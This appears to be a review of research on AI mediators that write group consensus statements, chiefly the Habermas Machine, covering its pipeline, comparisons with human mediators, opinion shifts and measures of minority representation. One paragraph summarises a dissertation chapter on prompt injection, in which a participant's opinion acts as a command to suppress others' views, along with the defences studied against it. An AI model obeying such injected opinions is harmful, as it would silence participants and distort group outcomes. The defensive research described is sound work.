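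This comparison favours the search methods, because they optimise the same quantity, calculated by the same model, as the final score. A further experiment on five questions allows a fairer one. Google's Gemma 2 wrote the statements, and Blair and Larson scored them with Gemma 2, with Llama, and with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which ranked the six statements on behalf of each participant. Lower is better in every column:

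| Method | Surprise, scored by Gemma | Surprise, scored by Llama | Worst rank any participant gave (GPT-4.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 drafts | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Best of 10 drafts | 9.03 | 7.67 | 4.33 |
| Best of 5 drafts | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Finite lookahead | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Habermas Machine, 5 drafts | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

When another model does the scoring, most of the advantage of searching word by word disappears, and writing 50 drafts and keeping the one with the best minimum score does at least as well. The last two columns also bear on the choice of rule. With five drafts each, selecting by the minimum clearly beats the Habermas Machine's ranked vote on Llama's score, which measures much the same thing as the selection did. The two are almost level on GPT-4.1's rankings. The systems differ in more than the rule, so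 the comparison is imperfect, but it gives no strong reason to prefer either rule.

No people rated these statements, but Blair and Larson did check their measure against 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion. The correlation was positive and rose as the model saw more of each person's opinion, but they call it "still somewhat low". One example suggests why. Asked "Are we living in a golden age of democracy?", one of the five participants said yes, arguing that democracy belongs to the people. Beam search, which had the best score on this question, produced a statement beginning "We are not living in a golden age of democracy". The best-of-four statement conceded that most Western countries have relatively high levels of freedom compared with the past, and its score was much worse. The person who said yes would surely have preferred the best-of-four statement. Short, predictable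 sentences on the right subject seem to score well even when they contradict the person.

### Majority rule as an instruction

A designer can also state the rule in the model's instructions. Gudiño-Rosero (2026) does this with majority rule in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral dissertation from Toulouse. Augmented democracy is César Hidalgo's idea that software agents could represent citizens' preferences, so that people have a say on individual policies as well as on which candidate to elect.

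The dissertation first examines how well such agents predict people's choices. Volunteers in Brazil chose between pairs of proposals from a set of 67, taken from the programmes of the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. Fine-tuned language models predicted unseen choices more accurately than did the assumption that everyone always backs their own side's candidate. Adding the models' predictions to a random sample of people also gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone. A majority vote or a utilitarian rule needs accurate totals, but a Rawlsian rule needs an accurate prediction for each individual, which is harder.

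The consensus model appears in a later chapter, on prompt injection. In this kind of attack, a participant writes an opinion that works as a command to the model, for example to suppress other people's views. Gudiño-Rosero uses data from a 2023 UK deliberation experiment to test how the success of these attacks depends on the balance of opinions and the attacker's rhetoric. The defence combines a detector for injected commands, a structured representation of each opinion, and reinforcement learning. Gudiño-Rosero concludes that models resist these attacks better when they reason.

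An explicit majority rule is convenient for this purpose because it supplies a right answer. If three out of five people favour a policy and the statement opposes it, a tester can see the error without asking anyone to rate the text. A statement chosen by mean predicted agreement can't be checked this way. But majority rule, though the clearest rule to enforce, is also hard on dissenters. In the A, B and C example, four of the five people prefer A, so majority rule picks it even though the fifth strongly rejects it. The chapter is about protecting the rule from manipulation, not about whether participants would endorse the resulting statements.

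## The 2024 mediator: tests against human writers and without critiques

The Habermas Machine, built by Tessler and colleagues, let participants write critiques of a statement and then revised the text. Participants in the 2022 study could rate a statement but could not say which sentence they objected to. Tessler and colleagues also compared the model with people who wrote statements for the same groups, which the earlier study had not done.

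### One question from start to finish

A session lasted about an hour. Groups of up to five people took three questions in turn, such as "should we lower the voting age to 16?", and they knew that an algorithm was writing the group statements. Each question took about 15 minutes:

1. Each person spent five minutes writing an opinion in private. The limits were 10 and 200 words, and the average was 65.
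2. The writing model read all the opinions and drafted 16 group statements.
3. The reward model read one person's opinion at a time and predicted how that person would rank the 16 drafts.
4. The system counted the predicted rankings as ballots, using the Schulze method, and kept the winning draft. It went through steps 2 to 4 four times, which gave the group four statements.
5. The participants rated the four statements for agreement and quality, then ranked them. The Schulze method picked a winner again, this time from real ballots.
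6. Everybody read the winner and wrote a critique of it in private.
7. The writing model drafted revised statements from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques. A second simulated election and a second real one followed.
8. Each person chose between the first winner and the revised winner, and answered a short survey about whether their view had changed.

By this count, the model wrote 64 drafts in the first round, and the participants saw four of them. They made the final choice among those four, but the other 60 had already been eliminated based on the reward model's predictions. If the reward model mispredicts one participant's preferences, the draft that person would have liked best may never reach the participants' vote.

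Tessler and colleagues call this caucus mediation, in which a mediator talks to each party in private and then proposes something that all of them might accept. Group members learn what the others think only from the group statement, so a forceful speaker can't dominate and nobody has to defend an unpopular view in front of the others. Tessler and colleagues concede that this also removes body language and the chance to build relationships with other participants.

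The name therefore fits the hoped-for result better than the procedure, since Habermas expected people to reach agreement by giving one another reasons. At a talk in Boston in February 2025, Jose L. Marti of Pompeu Fabra University asked whether the system helped people reach agreement by argument or only collected agreement that already existed. Tessler answered that the approach is "minimally deliberative", according to The GovLab's report of the event, *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025).

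### What changed since 2022

| | 2022 system | Habermas Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Size of reward model | 70 billion parameters | 1.4 billion parameters |
| What the reward model learned from | Ratings | Rankings |
| How the system combined its predictions | Mean score | Ranked vote |
| Critiques | None | One round |
| Human competition | Other members' opinions | Mediators writing for the group |
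| Preregistration | None reported | Yes |
| Participants | Online crowd workers | Crowd workers, plus a representative UK sample of 200 |

The smaller reward model needs less compute for each prediction, which helps when one question requires several hundred. The researchers also trained it to predict whether a person had rated a statement's quality high or low, so its predicted votes may be slightly biased towards well-written drafts. The writing model is still a fine-tuned Chinchilla. Its training examples came from 578 groups discussing 1,630 questions, and this time they included critiques.

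Preregistration means the researchers publicly recorded their sample sizes, rules for excluding people and main analyses in advance. This left them less room to choose whichever analysis looked best afterwards, which matters because the same team built the system, designed the tests and analysed the results.

### Against people doing the same job

To test the machine against human writers, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 people for 75 groups of six. They randomly chose one mediator per group, trained that person to write group statements, and promised a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The bonuses could add about half to a mediator's basic pay. For each of four questions the group discussed, the other members saw one statement from their mediator and one from the machine, without a round of critiques.

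Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. In a statistical model that allows for differences between people and questions, the estimated chance of preferring the machine's statement was 57.5% (interval 53.5% to 61.4%), a small but clear preference. Participants also agreed more strongly with the machine's statements (odds ratio 1.36). With that ratio, a person who had an even chance of rating the mediator's statement above some point on the agreement scale would have about a 58% chance of rating the machine's statement above it. Participants also rated the machine's statements as better written (odds ratio 1.54).

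In 2022, the system's statements received higher average ratings than other members' opinions 78% of the time. The 2022 and 2024 tests differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but a person trying to write for the whole group seems much harder to beat than one only giving an opinion.

The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105 for the human mediators'. The researchers had tried to prevent this by revising the mediators' instructions over several pilot tests until they wrote more. Length affected participants' rankings, agreement and quality ratings. When the researchers controlled for length, participants still agreed more with the machine's statements. Tessler and colleagues do not report the same for the rankings, which produced the 56% figure, so some of that lead may be due to length.

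Length may or may not be a flaw in the comparison. The extra twenty-one words are about one sentence, which is enough to mention one more member's concern. If people liked the statement for that reason, the added length improved it. But people may also like a longer text that adds nothing. A reward model trained on their rankings would learn this preference too, and would then favour longer drafts in the simulated election.

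Newer models are likely to make length harder to control. *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) compares attempts by people and language models to calm online arguments. The models' messages were longer and denser by about one and a half standard deviations, and much harder to read. Anyone who repeats the human-mediator test with a current model should probably set the same word limit for the human mediators and the model.

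### What the outside raters saw

Group members were judging texts about their own opinions, so the researchers also asked 155 outsiders to rate the statements on nine qualities. The outsiders found the machine's statements clearer and more informative (p = 0.001), less illogical (p = 0.022), better at capturing the majority's view (p = 0.037) and less likely to express the writer's personal opinion (p = 0.028). They saw no reliable difference in whether a statement fairly summarised the opinions, included the minority's view or was polarising.

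With nine qualities tested, a few p-values can fall below 0.05 by chance. A strict correction would lower the threshold to about 0.006, and only the result for clarity and information would pass.

Tessler and colleagues list "perceived fairness" among the qualities on which outside judges rated the machine higher, and the paper's abstract uses the word "unbiased". The closest support for either is the finding about the writer's personal opinion. Keeping that opinion out of a statement is a virtue in a mediator, and it makes sense that a crowd worker with views on Brexit would let some of them through. But when the researchers asked directly whether the statement was a fair summary, the machine had no clear advantage.

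### How strong was the competition?

The mediators were crowd workers given the role by chance. They had some training and a financial incentive, but a professional would have years of practice and would normally ask people questions before drafting. Each mediator wrote one statement in several minutes. The machine took seconds, chose its statement from 16 drafts, and had learned from the judgements of more than 2,000 people. The result shows that the task is hard for an ordinary person, as Tessler and colleagues say, but it is not evidence that the machine would beat a good mediator.

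The missing critique round also makes the result harder to interpret. In the other experiments, participants usually preferred the machine's statement after it was revised in response to their critiques. Human mediators might have improved as much or more with the same feedback, since many people are good at working out what an irritated critic really wants. The test compared only first drafts, so it didn't measure this.

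The small groups, on the other hand, favoured the human mediators. Five opinions of 65 words each fill about a page, which anyone can read and keep in mind. A person given a hundred opinions and a few minutes to write would have little chance of producing a good statement. Tessler and colleagues see the machine's main promise in its speed and ability to serve large groups, more than in its narrow win over people. But no group in their experiments had more than five members, so they have not shown that the machine's statements stay good when a hundred people contribute.

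Studies in this field often compare AI mediators with amateurs, and *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) does too. The human mediators and the language model had the same written instructions and the same access to the parties' stated priorities, which at least makes the comparison even. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) covers an earlier stage, when a mediator prepares someone to negotiate. An AI system and human mediators raised people's trust and confidence by about the same amount. But when both tried to infer what the person wanted, the AI's typical error was 0.61 and the human mediators' was 0.95. If that holds elsewhere, a machine's advantage may lie more in guessing preferences than in dealing with people.

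### Did the critiques help?

At the end of each question, participants in the main experiments chose between the first winning statement and the revised one. The three cohorts chose the revised statement 68%, 64% and 66% of the time. The preference remained when the researchers controlled for length.

But people saw the revised statement after putting more work into it, and people tend to value what they have worked for. To rule this out, Tessler and colleagues recruited another 245 people in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques as usual, then ranked statements from two versions of the machine, one that was given the critiques and one that was not. Effort and timing were therefore the same for both.

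People still ranked the statements that used their critiques higher (p = 0.004, after controlling for length). If the reported coefficient of 0.34 works like the others in the paper, people would choose those statements about 58% of the time in an otherwise even choice, compared with 64–68% in the main experiments. The gap may mean little, because the figures come from different people and different comparisons, but one would expect a gap like this if some of the original preference came from the effort.

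This and the 2022 test that left out some members' opinions are good evidence that the system responds to what the particular people in a group write.

The critique tests don't establish why people liked the revised text. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) calls the Habermas Machine result "underdetermined". Participants may have engaged with opposing opinions and reasoned their way to common ground, or the model may have found wording that everyone found acceptable enough. Either would produce the same ratings. The critiques show that people read the statement closely enough to ask for changes they later liked, but a person can ask for a change without considering why others liked the original wording.

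### Which parts did the work

The fine-tuned writer and the simulated election are separate parts, so the researchers could compare versions with both, with only the writer, with only the election, and with neither.

In one session, on whether voting should be compulsory, the group ranked a statement from each of the four. The full system's statement won the first ballot. It acknowledged some benefits of compulsory voting but mainly opposed it, and suggested that the government invest in raising turnout without coercion, which none of the participants had proposed. After the critiques, the winning statement came from the version with the fine-tuned writer and no election. It differed from the first winner only in minor details, and one member still disagreed with the rest at the end.

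Over the whole experiment, the simulated election mattered most, unlike in 2022. This is encouraging for anyone building such a system now, because a current model can write a decent paragraph from a prompt alone. The small model that predicts votes may be the only part that still needs special training.

The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro supports the same conclusion. It tested how well the models predicted people's rankings, and Gemini wrote no statements. The researchers gave Gemini a participant's opinion and the candidate statements, asked it for a ranking, and separately measured the probability it assigned to the wording of each statement. Both methods did better than chance but clearly worse than the 1.4-billion-parameter Chinchilla reward model at predicting both individual rankings and the group's result.

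The second method is close to Blair and Larson's surprise score, which tracked people's ratings only loosely, so it was not a strong way to use Gemini. Asking Gemini for a ranking was a fairer test. GPT-4o did well at a similar task for Fish and colleagues, but their statements on abortion probably differed more from one another than drafts based on the same five opinions would.

Both models are now several generations old. It is unclear whether training on rankings from a couple of thousand people still helps more than a very large increase in model size, although Tessler and colleagues expected that a larger fine-tuned model would outperform both.

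### Tests with newer models

Nobody appears to have asked a group whether it prefers the Habermas Machine's statement or one from a 2025 or 2026 model. The closest studies either use machines as judges or give the AI a different task.

Blair and Larson also scored the Habermas Machine's original statements, which did worse on the surprise measure than those from the version running on Llama (15.69 against 9.67). They suggest that this may be because a different model wrote the original statements. Llama also did the scoring, and text in a model's own style tends to score as less surprising.

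*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent test, a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. Michiel Bakker, of the Habermas Machine team, is a co-author. Each agent interviews its user, writes an opinion for them, may propose a group statement, and ranks all the proposed statements. The website uses the Schulze method to pick the winner.

The researchers took the opinions from ten of these deliberations and compared ten ways of turning them into one statement, all using Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Two other models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as judges. They decided, on behalf of each user, whether a statement represented that person better than one that Gemini had written in a single call. They also scored from 1 to 5 how easily a policymaker could act on it. Five of the ten methods bear on the Habermas Machine:

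| Method | Wins against the single call (GPT judge, Claude judge) | Ease of acting on it (GPT judge, Claude judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | 50%, 50% (by definition) | 1.8, 1.4 |
| Single call, told to be specific | 26%, 87% | 3.9, 2.9 |
| Agents write and rank, Schulze method | 62%, 93% | 2.2, 1.5 |
| Same rankings, Bradley-Terry count | 57%, 88% | 2.3, 1.6 |
| One model writes 15 drafts, agents rank, Bradley-Terry count | 24%, 36% | 2.3, 1.8 |

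Low and colleagues found that the results changed little when they replaced the Schulze method with a Bradley-Terry count, which estimates each statement's strength from how often it beats the others. The results depended far more on who wrote the drafts. The last method, in which one model writes the drafts and a vote chooses among them, is the closest to the Habermas Machine. It lost to the single call under both judges.

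This is weak evidence that the 2024 design may not carry over to stronger models. The 15 drafts in the last method were deliberately different from one another, unlike the Habermas Machine's, and there was no critique round. The drafts also came from one call, whereas the agents' own statements had built up over weeks. No user rated any of the statements, and the two judges disagreed badly about the statement that Gemini wrote when told to be specific, so at least one of them is a poor stand-in for the users.

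*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested newer models in live discussions among real people. Groups of three chatted by text for five minutes, then divided real donations among charities. Groups that agreed more had more influence on where the money went. In the first experiment, 204 people tried Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators. In the second, 675 people had some discussions with Gemini, which followed one of two strategies, and others without a facilitator.

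Parisi and colleagues did not include a human facilitator for comparison. They argue that nobody hires a professional for a five-minute meeting, so the realistic alternative is no facilitator. That choice is reasonable for their setting and would be for many uses of the Habermas Machine, but it would be a poor one for a citizens' assembly, which can usually afford trained staff.

Facilitation did not significantly increase agreement in the second experiment, which was large enough to have a good chance of detecting even a small effect (about a fifth of a standard deviation). Participants still preferred having a facilitator, mainly because they felt it made the discussion more inclusive, although the transcripts showed that participation was no more equal. The facilitators also shifted some charities' share of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points. Leading a chat differs from writing a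 statement, but the finding is a reason for caution about the Habermas Machine's win rates, because people can prefer an AI's help even when it doesn't increase their agreement.

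## Surveys before and after: did people change their minds?

A person can rank one statement above another without changing their view of the question. To find out whether views had changed, Tessler and colleagues had participants rate the position statements twice, just before the first question and just after the last, about an hour apart.

They summarised each group's answers as "group agreement", the gap between the share of members on one side of the position statement and the share on the other. If 80% of a group agree that "Taxes are too high" and 20% disagree, group agreement is 60 percentage points. An even split gives 0 and a unanimous group gives 100. Neutral members count towards the size of the group but towards neither side, so a group with four members in favour and one neutral scores 80.

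The measure depends on which side people are on, not on how strongly they feel. In a group split four to one, the score stays at 60 if the dissenter moves from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree", but rises to 100 if they move from "somewhat disagree" to "somewhat agree".

Group agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three main cohorts. In the first, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%, and the other two showed similar shifts. In a group of five, agreement would rise eight points if one dissenter joined the majority on one question in five, a net change of about one answer in 25. Groups that started out unanimous had no room to rise. If they stayed unanimous, the divided groups in the first cohort gained about 11 points on average.

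Participants' own accounts suggest more movement. In 30.1% of rounds, they said their view had moved closer to the group's, and in 60.3% they reported no change. But when asked which text best expressed their current view, they chose the final group statement over their original opinion two times out of three. Evidently, many people who reported no change still preferred the group's wording to the paragraph they had written in five minutes.

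### People who only read one another's opinions

A rise in agreement between two surveys is weak evidence without a comparison group, because people who answer the same questions twice may converge anyway. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analysed two large online deliberative polls about the metaverse and generative AI. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample reads balanced briefings, discusses the topic in small groups and questions experts. Opinions in the control group, which only filled in the two surveys, consistently became less spread out.

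Tessler and colleagues recruited a further 372 people, in 75 groups, for comparison. These participants wrote opinions as usual but then rated one another's opinions instead of seeing a group statement. Their group agreement did not change significantly (−0.5 points, with an interval of roughly −2.6 to 1.6). The researchers also tested whether this change differed from the change in the other cohorts, because a significant rise in one cohort and a non-significant one in another would not establish a difference between them. The difference was significant (p = 0.006).

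Writing an opinion, answering the survey twice and reading four other people's views therefore do not explain the rise in the main cohorts. But the control also lacked the critique round, so it differed from the main cohorts in more than one way. The paper describes it as an additional cohort, not as a random share of the same recruits, so its members may also have differed in other ways.

The experiment with human mediators helps address the critique problem because it also had no critique round. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence on the rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's. They suggest that the mediation may cause the convergence, whether a person or a machine writes the statement. The LessWrong post *Habermas Machine*, which draws on the paper's supplement, reports that the machine and the human mediators raised group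 agreement by about the same amount.

However, everyone in that experiment read a statement from each source, so the machine's statement could have changed people's minds even when they preferred the human one. The rounds in which the human mediator's statement won may also have been unusual, perhaps because the group was already close to agreement. The result makes it less likely that an AI is necessary, but a proper test would give some groups only human statements.

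Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a different concern in a letter to *Science*. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'* (2025), they argue that participants may have judged the process differently because they saw the machine as objective, perhaps because they misunderstood how it ranks statements. Participants knew that an algorithm wrote the text, and some may have moved towards it because they took it as a neutral report of where the group stood. Opinions also converged with human mediators, which suggests that this is not the whole explanation.

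Tessler and colleagues also found that the more a person endorsed the final statement, the more closely their later position followed the other members' initial positions. They take this as a sign that a good statement allowed people to shift. But the study did not assign how much each person endorsed the statement, so it is equally possible that people who were already shifting liked it more.

The surveys don't measure how long the changes lasted. Participants took the last one within minutes of the last statement, and the paper reports no follow-up.

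### Which way people moved

Groups moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, with the initially larger side growing in 29–32% of rounds and the smaller side in 20–26%. Random inconsistency between the two surveys would tend to produce the opposite pattern. In a group split four to one, for example, four people could switch to the minority by chance but only one could switch to the majority. The shift towards the majority is therefore probably real.

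Tessler and colleagues say in their 2026 essay that participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view and usually felt they had influenced the outcome. This is evidence against open pressure, but people sometimes conform without realizing it.

Goyal and colleagues offer a better way to tell conformity from reconsideration. If everybody in a population moves halfway towards the average, opinions converge, but the order of people from most to least in favour stays the same. If people weigh the arguments, some supporters should become sceptics and some sceptics should become supporters, so the order changes. The researchers measure this with Kendall's τ, which is based on whether, in each pair of people, the one who was more in favour before is still more in favour afterwards. A τ of 1 means that no pair swapped places.

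In the two polls, which had 6,342 and 1,529 participants, the people who deliberated changed places more than the control group on 97% and 93% of the questions, respectively. Their opinions converged on some questions and spread out on others. Goyal and colleagues also cite a review of eighty papers on deliberation, which found increases in polarisation about as often as decreases. Convergence is therefore not a reliable sign that people have deliberated. Researchers can't tell from group agreement alone whether participants reconsidered or drifted towards the middle, but they could calculate τ from the public Habermas Machine data.

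At a third event, held at US colleges, Goyal and colleagues could link transcripts to the surveys. Groups whose members spoke in favour of a proposal tended to shift towards it, and more so when the speakers gave reasons. Raising points that nobody had mentioned yet made no comparable difference. Even members who said nothing on the topic shifted, though slightly less. The event had no control group, so these are only correlations, but they suggest that listening to a discussion can change people's views in a way that reading separate opinions did not in 2024.

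### A citizens' assembly online

Crowd workers choose to take part in studies, so Tessler and colleagues also ran the procedure with 200 people recruited by the Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that selects members for citizens' assemblies by sortition, a lottery balanced to match the population. This group matched the UK on age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. The participants met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. Unlike members of most real assemblies, they did not hear from experts first.

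Group agreement rose much as it had among the crowd workers. Every group also discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could see whether opinion across the whole assembly moved in one direction. In an exploratory analysis, it did on five of the nine:

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after | Evidence for a shift in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | Strong (p < 0.001) |
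| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% | Strong (p < 0.001) |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | Marginal (p < 0.05) |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | Marginal (p < 0.05) |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% | Marginal (p < 0.05) |

Opinion on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free universal childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings was not statistically significant. Only the results on prisons and asylum would clearly remain significant after a strict correction for testing nine questions.

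The asylum result is the most interesting, because movement towards the majority view does not readily explain it. Support began at 39%, so most groups probably did not start with a majority in favour. Some of the other 61% were presumably neutral, so opponents may not have been a majority either. Something in the process moved people towards a view that most had not held at the start.

People may just have become more inclined to say yes. All five shifts in the table were towards agreeing with the position statement, and they don't all have the same political slant, since encouraging national pride is usually a cause of the right and easier asylum one of the left. Survey researchers know that some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, and reading several drafts that answer a "should we" question may strengthen the habit. Giving half the groups the opposite wording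 ("We should not make it easier...") would test this.

The assembly had no control group of its own. The 372 people in the opinion-exposure cohort were not part of the assembly, and their results concern agreement within groups, not whether many groups shifted their views in the same direction.

### Did the model steer them?

If the language model had a political lean from its training, its statements could have pulled every group in the same direction. Tessler and colleagues tested for this by scoring the text of each opinion and statement on a scale from "disagree" to "agree". For each group, they calculated the share of statements that fell on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion, then checked whether groups with a larger share moved further towards agreeing.

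The relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The estimated slope was 0.11, with an interval of about −0.03 to 0.25, so the data are consistent with either no effect or a positive one. The test used only about 125 observations, too few to detect a small effect reliably.

The test also records only which side of the median a statement falls on, so a statement slightly on the "agree" side counts the same as an emphatic one. A statement could sit exactly at the median and still give better reasons for one side, which might matter if people respond to well-argued points, as the college discussions suggest. And if the model leaned the same way with every group that discussed a question, those groups would have similar scores, so comparing them would detect little of the model's influence. Tessler and colleagues say the result "argues against" model bias as the cause of the shifts,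 but it is only weak evidence. Comparing the shifts under two different models, or under a model and a human mediator, would be more convincing.

### Reflection with an AI, then discussion without one

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, kept the AI out of the group altogether. In their experiment, run at Google DeepMind, 1,173 Americans each read a short neutral briefing on one policy and rated it from 1 to 7. The policies were work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by police, and an end to federal funding for public broadcasters. The researchers then assigned people at random to spend seven minutes in one of three ways:

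- watching an irrelevant video
- writing about their view, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason
- discussing the same points with a chatbot, Google's Gemma 4, which had instructions to stay neutral and not to persuade

After rating the policy again, people formed 391 groups of three, each drawn from a single condition. They discussed the policy by text for ten minutes, with no AI present, and rated it a last time. The chatbot is similar to the "deliberative coach" that Tessler and colleagues propose in their essay to help people clarify their views before a group meets.

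Li and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether reflection improved the discussion, and it did when the chatbot guided it. About 62% of the chatbot groups had a better discussion than the median video group, according to a language model that scored the messages for reasons given, respect and attempts at compromise. (The scoring model was also Gemma 4, but its scores agreed fairly well with those of another model and of human raters.)

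Opinions also converged in the groups that never used the chatbot. Li and colleagues measured the distance between the two most extreme opinions in each group just before and just after the discussion. It shrank by 0.37 points in the video groups, 0.45 in the writing groups and 0.56 in the chatbot groups. Each decrease was significant, but they report no test comparing the three, so it is unclear whether the chatbot added anything. Overall, people's ratings shifted by nearly the same amount in the video, writing and chatbot groups (0.79, 0.76 and 0.73 points). People who had talked to the chatbot made more of that shift before the discussion and less during it.

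The average rating also moved in the same direction in all three conditions, by about a third of a point against both facial recognition and work requirements. Many separate groups can therefore shift the same way without AI, which makes the shared shifts in the UK assembly less suspicious.

The video condition also shows roughly how much opinions fluctuate on their own. After seven minutes of irrelevant video, 17.4% of people gave a different rating, and 6.4% moved between for, neutral and against. These fluctuations go in both directions, so they don't raise group agreement on average. But they are large compared with the net change of about one answer in 25 in the 2024 experiments, which is why those experiments needed hundreds of groups to detect that change.

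### Reading, mediation and discussion

| Condition | How people met other views | Did they converge? |
|---|---|---|
| Tessler and colleagues, main cohorts | Group statements by an AI, plus critiques | Yes |
| Tessler and colleagues, rounds a human mediator won | One statement by a person and one by an AI | Yes (exploratory) |
| Tessler and colleagues, opinion exposure | Read and rated separate opinions | No |
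| Li and colleagues, video groups | Ten minutes of live discussion | Yes |
| Li and colleagues, chatbot groups | Chatbot first, then live discussion | Yes |
| Goyal and colleagues, survey only | Not at all | Yes |
| Goyal and colleagues, deliberation | Briefings, live discussion and experts | On some questions |

Together, the two DeepMind experiments suggest that groups can converge without an AI, and without any mediator if the members can talk to one another. This fits with Parisi and colleagues' finding that an AI facilitator did not significantly increase agreement in live chats about charities. Reading a set of separate opinions seems not to be enough, since people converged only when a mediator had combined the opinions into one text or the members had answered each other. Perhaps people move when they see how their view and an opponent's might fit together, and with only a list of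 opinions they have to work that out alone.

That explanation is a guess, because no experiment has compared all these conditions. The two studies used different countries, questions, group sizes and measures, so their effect sizes can't be compared. Li and colleagues also had no condition without discussion, and in the deliberative polls, people who only answered surveys converged too. Some of the 0.37-point fall in the video groups may therefore have come from answering the question again.

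In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that Tessler and colleagues never measured whether participants gained respect for those they disagreed with. Li and colleagues asked a similar question, about empathy for the other side. Before the discussion, people who had used the chatbot reported slightly more empathy than people who had written alone. Afterward, the chatbot groups did not report significantly more than the video groups, perhaps because talking to real opponents had given everyone much the same experience.

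In 88 of the 391 groups, nobody held an opposing view at the start, and members of these groups became more extreme during the discussion in all three conditions. On a scale from 0 (neutral) to 3 (strongly for or against), their average rose from 2.08 to 2.39, while the average in mixed groups barely changed. A group whose ratings go from 5, 6 and 7 to 7, 7 and 7 has converged by Li and colleagues' measure, but only by moving to the extreme. The 2024 measure, group agreement, would stay at 100 for such a group, so it can't show whether the roughly one-fifth of groups that began unanimous also became more extreme.

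## Measuring the text: are minority views in the statement?

In the surveys, more people moved towards the majority in their group than away from it. That doesn't show whether the statements they read had favoured the majority, so Tessler and colleagues measured the statements' wording.

### Putting opinions on a line

A text encoder is a program that turns a passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The researchers used an encoder that produces 768 numbers per passage. For each question, they did the following:

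1. They encoded two short texts that take opposite sides, for example a "yes" text in favour of raising taxes and a "no" text against it.
2. They drew a straight line from the "no" embedding to the "yes" embedding and called it the position axis.
3. They encoded every opinion and every group statement and projected each one onto the axis, which means finding the point on the line closest to it.
4. They sorted members into majority and minority by their ratings of the position statement, so this step did not depend on the encoder.
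5. They looked for the mixture of the members' scores that came closest to the group statement's score. The weights in the mixture could not be negative and had to add up to 1. The minority's weight is the sum of the weights on its members' opinions. The researchers estimated it separately for each kind of split, such as four against one, and averaged the results.

If n, y and x are the embeddings of the "no" text, the "yes" text and the passage, the score can be written as

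$$s(x) = \frac{(x-n)\cdot(y-n)}{|y-n|^2}$$

A passage identical to the "no" text scores 0 and one identical to the "yes" text scores 1. Suppose four members of a group score 0.7 each and a dissenter scores 0.2. A statement that scores 0.6 gives the dissenter a weight of 0.2, one person's share in a group of five, because 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. A statement that scores 0.7 gives the dissenter no weight.

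Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their weight in the first statements was also 0.29. After the critiques it rose to 0.36, with a standard error of 0.03, so the increase is unlikely to be chance. At 0.36, each minority member counted for about 1.4 times as much as each majority member. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals mostly to the majority, so most of the objections come from the minority, and the revision responds to them. Groups usually preferred the revised text, which suggests that it did not simply replace the majority's position with the minority's.

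Also, 96% of the statements scored between the group's two most extreme opinions. If a sixth person wrote an opinion and all six scores were independent draws from the same distribution, the sixth would fall between the extremes of the other five only 67% of the time. The statements therefore fell within the group's range much more often than another person's opinion would, although a vague paragraph would also do well on this test.

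The researchers also checked whether people had moved towards the majority because most of the statements they saw favoured it. Groups that saw a larger share of majority-leaning statements did not move significantly further towards the majority (slope 0.058, interval roughly −0.08 to 0.20).

### What a weight of 0.36 leaves out

The position axis is a fairly rough measure. Its scores correlated at 0.64 with people's ratings of the position statement, so they account for about 41% of the variation in those ratings. Some of the rest is presumably noise in the ratings, and some comes from people who wrote a balanced paragraph but chose a side when asked.

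This roughness makes the match between 29% and 0.29 less impressive, because noise in the scores pulls the minority's estimated weight towards its share of the group. If the scores were pure noise, the best-fitting mixture would weight every member equally, because an even average has the smallest random error. The minority's weight would then equal its share of the group even if the statement had ignored everybody's opinion. The scores are not pure noise, and the 2022 test that left out some members' opinions showed that a similar model uses what people write.

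The rise to 0.36 is probably real, since it went against that pull, but the revised statements could have moved towards the middle of the axis either by adopting some of what the dissenter wants or by becoming vaguer. In the example above, a statement that scored 0.5 because it only called for more consultation would give the dissenter a weight of 0.4 while including none of their views.

The axis also measures which side a text takes and largely ignores its reasons. The speed-limit statement from 2022 rejected one participant's call for lower limits but kept that participant's points about fuel and pollution. On an axis from "don't lower the limit" to "lower the limit", those points would count for little. In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues call the measure imperfect for the related reason that common ground often involves a new framing that is not a mixture of the original opinions.

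The weight a statement gives to minority views does not show that dissenters feel represented by it. Outside raters who judged the text found no reliable difference between the machine's and the human mediators' statements in whether they included the minority's view. A more direct test of whether dissenters feel represented would compare how strongly minority members endorsed the first and revised statements, and the public data include those ratings.

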